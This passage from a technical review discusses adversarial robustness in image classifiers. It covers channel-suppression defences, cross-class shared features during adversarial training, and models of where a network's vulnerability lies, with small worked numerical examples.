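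CAS and CIFS suppress channels to improve robustness. Whether this helps depends on what the suppressed channels were doing, so these findings don't necessarily contradict the case for the two methods. In the following made-up network, each channel responds to a different, perpendicular pattern of pixels, and a change of size 1 in a pattern changes its channel by 1. A useful channel has the value 1 on the clean image, and an idle one has the value 0.

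| Channels and their weights | Margin between class scores | Size of gradient | L2 distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten useful, 0.1 each | 1 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| Two useful, 0.5 each | 1 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| Two useful, 0.5 each, and eight idle, 0.3 each | 1 | 1.10 | 0.9 |

Removing the eight idle channels in the last row increases the distance from 0.9 to 1.4, because the attacker could alter them even though they didn't help the classification. Cutting the useful channels from ten to two reduces the distance from 3.2 to 1.4, because the remaining two need larger weights to produce the same margin. CAS and CIFS are meant to produce the first change but could also cause the second. CIFS worked best with a mask that made the network rely on a few channels, yet most of its gain disappeared at the best checkpoint.

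The theory doesn't apply directly to these methods because it concerns fixed weights, whereas CAS and CIFS choose multipliers for each image. Measuring the size of the gradient in the same network with and without the mask would show which effect is larger.

The evidence on sparse networks is mixed too. Barsbey and colleagues cite studies in which sparsity improved robustness, and one in which moderate sparsity helped but extreme sparsity hurt. A common penalty used to remove filters also shrinks the weights, which helps robustness. In their tests, the harm from concentrating the weights outweighed this benefit only when the penalty was strong enough. They acknowledge that compression might also close off directions that natural images never use. Their results are therefore an argument against heavily concentrating the weights, but not against all channel removal.

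### Features that several classes share

A channel can also be useful to more than one class. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, study features such as wheels, which cars and trucks share. For each attacked test image, they multiply every feature just before the last layer by its weight for the true class. Averaging these contributions over all images of class $i$ gives a vector $A_i$, and the similarity of two classes is

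$$C_{ij}=\frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\lVert A_i\rVert_2\,\lVert A_j\rVert_2}$$

Suppose wheels contribute 3 to both the car score and the truck score, a car's roof contributes 2 to the car score only, and a cargo bed contributes 2 to the truck score only. The cosine similarity between the two classes' contributions is 9/13, or about 0.69. If wheels contributed only 1 and the other two features contributed 3 each, the similarity would be 0.1.

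Wei and colleagues add up the positive similarities over all ordered pairs of different classes, which gives at most 90 on CIFAR-10. (They abbreviate this score as CAS, but it has nothing to do with the defence of that name.) They tracked it during adversarial training with three budgets:

| Budget | Score, epoch 10 | Score, best checkpoint | Score, last checkpoint | Robust accuracy, epoch 10 | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
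|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

Sharing rises until the network is most robust, then drops as robust overfitting sets in. They saw a similar drop on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with L2 attacks, and in a small transformer. They attribute the drop to shared features also raising the score of the wrong class. Wheels make a car look a little like a truck, so once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels, even though wheels still help to tell cars from the other eight classes.

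At every budget, the score was higher at epoch 10 than at the last checkpoint, although the network was less robust at epoch 10, so the score alone does not measure robustness. The correlation also does not show that losing shared features causes robust overfitting, since memorising the training images could cause both. Training a network with a penalty that preserves the similarities would test whether the loss causes the overfitting.

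A mathematical model is meant to fill the gap. It has three classes, each with one feature of its own and one feature shared with each of the other two. All features present have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. With weight $w_1$ on the class's own feature and $w_2$ on the shared ones, the average gap between the true class and its strongest rival under attack works out as

$$w_1(\mu-2\varepsilon)+w_2\Big(\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}-2\varepsilon\Big)$$

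The strongest competing class is the one that lacks only the weaker of the image's two shared features, so the second bracket is smaller. For $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, this bracket becomes negative when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.36, and training then sets $w_2$ to zero.

Wei and colleagues also prove that a larger $w_2$, up to $w_1$, makes robust classification more likely, which would mean that training discards something useful. But their formula compares the true class with only one rival at a time. At $\varepsilon=0.4$, raising $w_2$ from zero to $w_1$ increases the chance of beating a given rival from 66% to 71%, but reduces the chance of beating both rivals, which correct classification requires, from 66% to 57%. Dropping the shared features at that budget therefore improves robustness in this model, so the measurements on real networks support the hypothesis better than the proof does.

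If the hypothesis is correct, a defence should not keep only the channels that are exclusive to one class. Suppose wheels add 2 to both "car" and "truck", and a roof adds 1 to "car". A car then leads "truck" by 1 and "ship" by 3. Without the wheel channel it leads both by only 1, so an attacker can more easily change the prediction to "ship". CAS and CIFS don't necessarily remove shared channels, because a channel that supports two classes can score highly for both. A method that rewards classes for using separate channels is more likely to remove them.

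The hypothesis could also explain why soft labels help. Adversarial training with labels from a teacher network kept about the same amount of sharing at the best and last checkpoints. ABSLD is hard to explain this way because it improves the weakest classes while giving them sharper labels.

### Is the vulnerability local at all?

Targeted fixes are based on the assumption that a network's weakness is in a particular place. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) describes images in which the weakness is not confined to particular pixels. A few patches of each image contain a strong, robust feature of the class, such as a cat's ear, and most contain a weak, non-robust feature that looks like noise.

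Suppose 2 patches of an image contain a robust feature of strength 5 and 98 contain a non-robust feature of strength 2. Early in training, the activation function in Li and Li's two-layer network makes each feature's influence grow with the cube of its strength. The robust patches contribute 2 × 125 = 250 and the non-robust patches contribute 98 × 8 = 784, so the network mostly learns the non-robust feature. An attacker who can change each patch by 2 can erase the non-robust feature everywhere but can only reduce the robust one from 5 to 3.

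Li and Li prove that, in their model, ordinary training leads to this failure and adversarial training suppresses the non-robust features and strengthens the robust ones. In the example, the attack leaves only the robust patches useful for learning. Their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN agree with these predictions. But the model assumes that non-robust features are spread over most of the image, so it isn't evidence that real ones are.

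A weakness spread across the image can still be concentrated inside the network. A convolutional filter responds to the same pattern at every position, so one filter could respond to the weak feature in all 98 patches. This would fit Coppola and Lee's finding that three first-layer channels were enough to make a network fail. It would also count against defences that protect selected image regions, since shielding ten of the 98 patches leaves 88 open to attack.

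Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, show that a weakness can be confined to a few directions. They deliberately made networks much more sensitive to patterns that hardly vary among natural images, and test accuracy stayed the same. A defender could in principle remove such a weakness without losing accuracy, but would never find it by measuring clean accuracy.

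In Li and Li's model, by contrast, the network uses the non-robust features to classify clean images. Deleting the filters for those features would remove most of what the network had learned. Zhang and colleagues' VGG-16 similarly stopped recognising clean images when they weakened its most sensitive channels too far. When a network relies on its weak channels to classify clean images, a repair has to teach it other features to use instead.
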